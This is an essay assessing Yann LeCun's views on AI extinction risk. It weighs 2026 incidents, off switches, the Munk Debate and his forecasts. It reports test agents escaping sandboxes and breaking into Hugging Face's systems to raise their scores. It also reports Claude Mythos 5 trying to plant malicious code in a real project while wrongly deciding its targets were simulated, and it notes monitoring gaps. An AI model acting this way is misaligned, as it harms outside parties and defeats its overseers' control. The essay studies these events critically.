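During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would raise their scores (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). The immediate consequences were limited. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to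 get malicious code into a real software project, but caused no real-world harm (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about such incidents and called them "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in this alternative.

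Good evidence supports his explanation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems after a configuration error had left the models online. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which partly explains what they did.

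Investigators also found faults in the models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the AISI test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training and the coverage of safeguards in its internal tests.

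The difference in bad runs between models also suggests that the sandbox was not the whole problem. All the runs involved the same challenge, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine bad runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, which apparently leaves one among the 79 that used other models. However, weaker models may have been unable to mount an attack, so the difference could reflect skill as much as willingness.

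LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people asked also partly supports his critics. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities and did not ask them to break into another company. If they did so because of the task they were given, then the designers left something important out of that task, which is the kind of mistake Russell and Byrnes warn about. In 2019 LeCun thought only someone "unbelievably stupid" would omit the safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI labs lacked a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right, but his reassurance in Paris depended on the people running the tests being competent.

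The incidents do not show that a takeover is likely, since the agents were trying to complete tests and people stopped them. They are also weak evidence about objective-driven AI, because the models involved were LLMs, which LeCun had long called hard to control. But they do cast doubt on his view that AI will reach a rat's level of intelligence before a person's. OpenAI's models found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which no rat could do. Rats may still understand the physical world better, but if so, AI can become dangerous at hacking before it has a rat's common sense.

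### The off switch, and choosing not to build

LeCun's simpler safeguards were the data centre's off switch and the option of not building a design that people realised was unsafe.

Switching AI systems off did work in 2026. UK AISI contained its incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, and OpenAI shut down another internal system that had escaped its sandbox. But somebody has to notice the problem first. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default, and the attack on Hugging Face went on over a weekend. Hugging Face reported it to the police before knowing whose models were responsible. One of the four cases Anthropic described happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant records. An AI that deliberately hid its activity would be even harder to catch.

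Only whoever runs the computer can switch a model off. LeCun favours releasing models openly, and a company that does so cannot turn off other people's copies, just as Meta could not after LLaMA leaked. He told TIME that open models had been available for years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or lethal pathogens that people predicted. He compared them with the printing press, whose benefits outweighed its misuse, and said that current systems posed no existential risk. This was a reasonable defence of the models available at the time, but a company could not withdraw a later open model that turned out to be dangerous.

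The decision not to build an unsafe system rests largely with its developers. New laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. According to Booth, OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack, and no law governs the security of models that companies use internally. LeCun wanted rules for products but not for research and development, and the July incidents all took place during testing.

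LeCun's argument requires companies to be willing to stop even when others don't, but a company that recognises a danger may still fear that its rivals will carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic, which often warns about AI risk, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a critical Center for AI Safety statement criticised Anthropic for this in November.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. This somewhat supports LeCun, because it suggests companies may withhold a model they consider unsafe.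 But the companies had already built these models, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test at the time.

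## Has LeCun changed his mind, and how have his forecasts fared?

On 22 June 2023, nine days after the Paris event, LeCun defended his position in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a six-month pause. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

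### The Munk Debate

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four speakers beforehand. Bengio thought it "almost certain" that once very powerful AI was easy to obtain, someone would give it malicious or misguided instructions. Tegmark worried about that too, and about machines that relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones. He also thought competition could cause harm without malice, because companies, armies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to rivals that let AI decide, until people had neither control nor an economic role.

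LeCun made much the same case as in Paris, calling AI safety "just another engineering problem". He added that bad actors would face better-funded opponents with more powerful AI. He also argued that people had given up dangerous technology before, such as the nuclear-powered cars that engineers considered in the 1950s. But nuclear cars were easy to give up, because ordinary cars already worked and no competitor was about to sell a nuclear one.

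Mitchell thought society had enough layers of protection to absorb the shocks AI might cause. She saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable or independent enough to replace people in making decisions. Her case depended on AI staying limited for a long time. LeCun expected machines to become smarter than people and trusted engineers to keep them obedient, so rapid progress would weaken her case more than his.

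*Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post about the event, quotes Tegmark as saying his side was only arguing that "the risk is not zero percent". LeCun called the risk "negligible". Since Tegmark's side claimed so little, the speakers were partly disagreeing about how much risk counts as a threat. Bengio also told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must think there is one. LeCun could have replied that a technology can have a safety problem without threatening humanity, as early jet engines did.

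Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The Munk Debates results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a swing of 3 points to LeCun and Mitchell, which implies 64% support at the end. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the swing as 4 points, and other published figures put final support as low as 61%. The voting system broke down that evening and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the two votes may not have included the same people.

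The majority side can lose a few points even if its speakers argued just as well as their opponents. If 9% of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost 6 points and gained 3, which matches the official net loss of 3 points. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but in this example 9% did, and most of the switches cancelled out.

LeCun's confidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe is unusual among AI researchers, though many share his view that other concerns matter more. The newest survey, from University College London, asked open-ended questions and found only 3% worried about an apocalypse, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities, as it had in smaller surveys in 2016 and 2022, and half the respondents put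 the chance of AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. The two results can both be right, because a researcher can believe in a 5% risk and still worry more about something else. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which is less than one five-hundredth of the 2023 median. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%, but all four mentioned extinction or something close to it, so comparing them can't show whether mentioning it raises the answers.

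### What he has said since

In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S.," he replied, according to TechSpot. He was now dismissing the threat in general, whereas in Paris he had ridiculed the idea of a takeover within minutes. Newspapers had attributed the broader view to him in 2023, and their description was now accurate.

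Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. By April 2026 the company had raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He has kept his view of extinction risk since leaving Meta, which is some evidence that Meta's interests don't explain it, although a pause in AI development would hurt a new AI company as well.

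LeCun thinks today's AI could be dangerous because it is incompetent. In his Brown lecture he said that AI agents mostly cannot predict the results of their actions, and that letting them act anyway "might be dangerous".

By May 2026 he was also attacking the warnings for their effects. He told Axios that extinction fears were "extremely destructive", because some high school students had become depressed after reading that AI would wipe out humanity. Even if he is right about the students, that doesn't show the warnings are false. He also advised people not to listen to the heads of AI companies, who he said had "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He was now accusing them of using fear to advertise their products, after accusing them in 2023 of using it to shut out competitors.

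Shortly after calling Amodei "deluded" in his interview with Forlini, LeCun spoke in Seoul on 12 October. A Korean-language report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, presents his remarks as a reply to Amodei, Altman and others who had raised the possibility of slowing AI development. LeCun said that AI taking over the world was only science fiction, and that current AI wasn't clever enough to control humanity. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule over people. Eight days earlier, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, had similarly called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Libération (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

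LeCun made both the jet aircraft comparison and the point about gradual progress at the Paris event, and his other main argument hasn't changed either. In a 2026 interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he predicted that even when AI systems are better than scientists at research, "we will still be their boss" (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). He is as blunt as he was, but he now criticizes the companies building the most advanced models rather than a scenario that his old friends took seriously.

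He did sound more relaxed about LLMs in Seoul. In 2023 he had told Griffiths that they were "intrinsically unsafe", but now he said that developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. That is more reassuring than his own explanation of fine-tuning supports. He had told Manyika that it covers the common questions and leaves a long tail of others, on which a seemingly brilliant system can suddenly talk nonsense.

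### When will human-level AI arrive?

His forecasts are a separate matter from his view of the risk. Since the Paris event he has made several with dates attached:

- In June 2023 he bet Griffiths that LLMs like ChatGPT would disappear within five years. They have until June 2028.
- That December he wrote that human-level AI was "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). This forecast runs until December 2028.
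- At Davos in January 2025 he expected a new paradigm for AI designs within three to five years (World Economic Forum's *Debating technology*), so between 2028 and 2030.
- By October 2025 he thought human-level AI was possible in 5 to 10 years with designs other than LLMs, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That means roughly 2030 to 2035.
- In April 2026 he said at Brown University that within five years people might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to it. He therefore doesn't expect it before 2031.

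None of these forecasts has failed yet. No AI in December 2026 can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, if those problems include cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. The forecast about LLMs looks the least likely to come true, because LLMs are still at the core of the strongest systems with eighteen months left.

LeCun shortened his longest estimate from "decades" in Paris to ten years in 2025. But his earliest date has moved later, from the end of 2028 to about 2030 and then 2031, so he has always put human-level AI at least five years away. These forecasts are consistent, since ruling out human-level AI by the end of 2028 didn't commit him to its arrival in 2029. The shifting dates do make it hard to tell whether AI progress since 2023 has changed his expectations.

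### What LLMs were not supposed to do

His claims about what LLMs lack are easier to check. In 2023 he told Griffiths that it was hard enough to get the best AI system to "run without crashing for an hour", and gave this as a reason not to expect a takeover any time soon. He was describing the systems of 2023, but that reason no longer holds, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

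In October 2024, LeCun said that LLMs lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and were not as smart as a house cat. A year later, according to Digital Watch, he added that they could not think at length about difficult problems the way people do. In May 2026, he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning".

Results from the following months are hard to reconcile with that last claim, that these systems are "not very good at reasoning." Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that in October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem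 in mathematics. The LessWrong author djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

LeCun has a partial defence, which he set out in his conversation with Manyika. He argued that a pure LLM never searches for a better answer, while some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He regards these systems as "no longer pure LLMs". Bengio made a similar point about the name in November 2025, arguing that the latest models were "not at all the same thing" as those of three years earlier (The Decoder). So LeCun may have been right that pure LLMs would never reason well. But he had concluded that the industry was taking the wrong approach, and companies made considerable progress by adding search and further training to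 their existing LLMs.

In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He had not made that exception in 2024. It revises his earlier claim that LLMs cannot reason, though he didn't present it as a revision. He explained that LLMs do well in these fields because the sequences are predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). That can't be the whole explanation, since nobody could have predicted the proof of an unsolved problem from existing text. He gave Manyika a better explanation, that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and learn from the grades.

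The exception doesn't contradict his larger claim that human-level AI requires an understanding of the physical world. But it is a large exception, because people design AI systems with mathematics and software, and a machine that excels at both could speed up the development of its successors.

### Robots and self-driving cars

LeCun's claims about robots are much better supported. He said in Seoul that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car has reached "level five", the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. He contrasted this with AI's ability to prove theorems, according to Jo's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026). The driverless taxi company Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, but in November California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, according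 to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

His explanation is that language is easy for a machine but video is not. A model that predicts text chooses from a finite list of words and can give each one a probability. Doing the same for every possible next frame of a video is impractical, because a frame contains countless unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. AMI Labs therefore works on the approach behind I-JEPA, the model Meta showed in Paris, which predicts an abstract description that leaves out such details. A known difficulty is that the network producing this description can give the same one for every input, which makes prediction trivial.

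This is a plausible account of why robots lag behind chatbots, but LeCun worked it out partly in hindsight. He told Manyika that he had spent at least ten years trying to teach machines by having them predict video, and had not expected the method to succeed mainly with text.

### What a wrong forecast would change

If LeCun is wrong and developers reach human-level AI within a few years by extending LLMs, he could no longer say that the danger is distant or that fears drawn from LLMs concern the wrong kind of machine. His argument that an AI need not want power would still hold, because it doesn't depend on when the AI is built. Engineers could also still find and fix faults step by step, though they would have less time.

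But they would be fixing a kind of machine that he considers unsafe. He told Griffiths that if scaling up LLMs did lead to human-level intelligence, "those systems will be intrinsically unsafe". This makes his estimate of the risk hard to defend. Say, for illustration, that human-level LLMs would bring a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. The total risk can then stay below 0.01% only if the chance of LLMs reaching human level is below 0.1%, because

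0.1% × 10% = 0.01%.

Even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1%, he would have to be 99% sure that LLMs will never get there. He may have used "unsafe" to mean something much milder than catastrophe, or he may expect people to refuse to build such systems. Otherwise his estimate requires more certainty about LLMs than his record of forecasting their reasoning abilities justifies.

### Hinton, Bengio and Ng

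The progress that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds did not change LeCun's. He told Griffiths that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" that spring about how near human-level AI was and had only then begun to worry about the consequences, while he and others had been thinking about them for a long time. ChatGPT had not surprised him much either, since researchers had seen the main advances two or three years before the public did.

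Bengio changed his mind because the recent advances had come from more computing power and data, not new science. But he told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, because preparing for it could take decades, as it has with climate change. By November 2025 he had redirected his research and career towards the problem, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. At the same event, Hinton made the fairly cautious forecast that within 20 years a machine would probably always win a debate against a person. Hinton and LeCun could agree on that date and still disagree about the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's estimate of the risk as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%.

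Andrew Ng took a position between theirs and LeCun's. He joined LeCun in opposing the six-month pause in spring 2023, but in June he said he was keeping an open mind about extinction risk.

Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about Hinton's change of mind without naming anything. When Griffiths asked which of his opponents' arguments gave him pause, LeCun said he had thought a lot about how to design AI for safety. He said he had come up with a potential solution, but nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."
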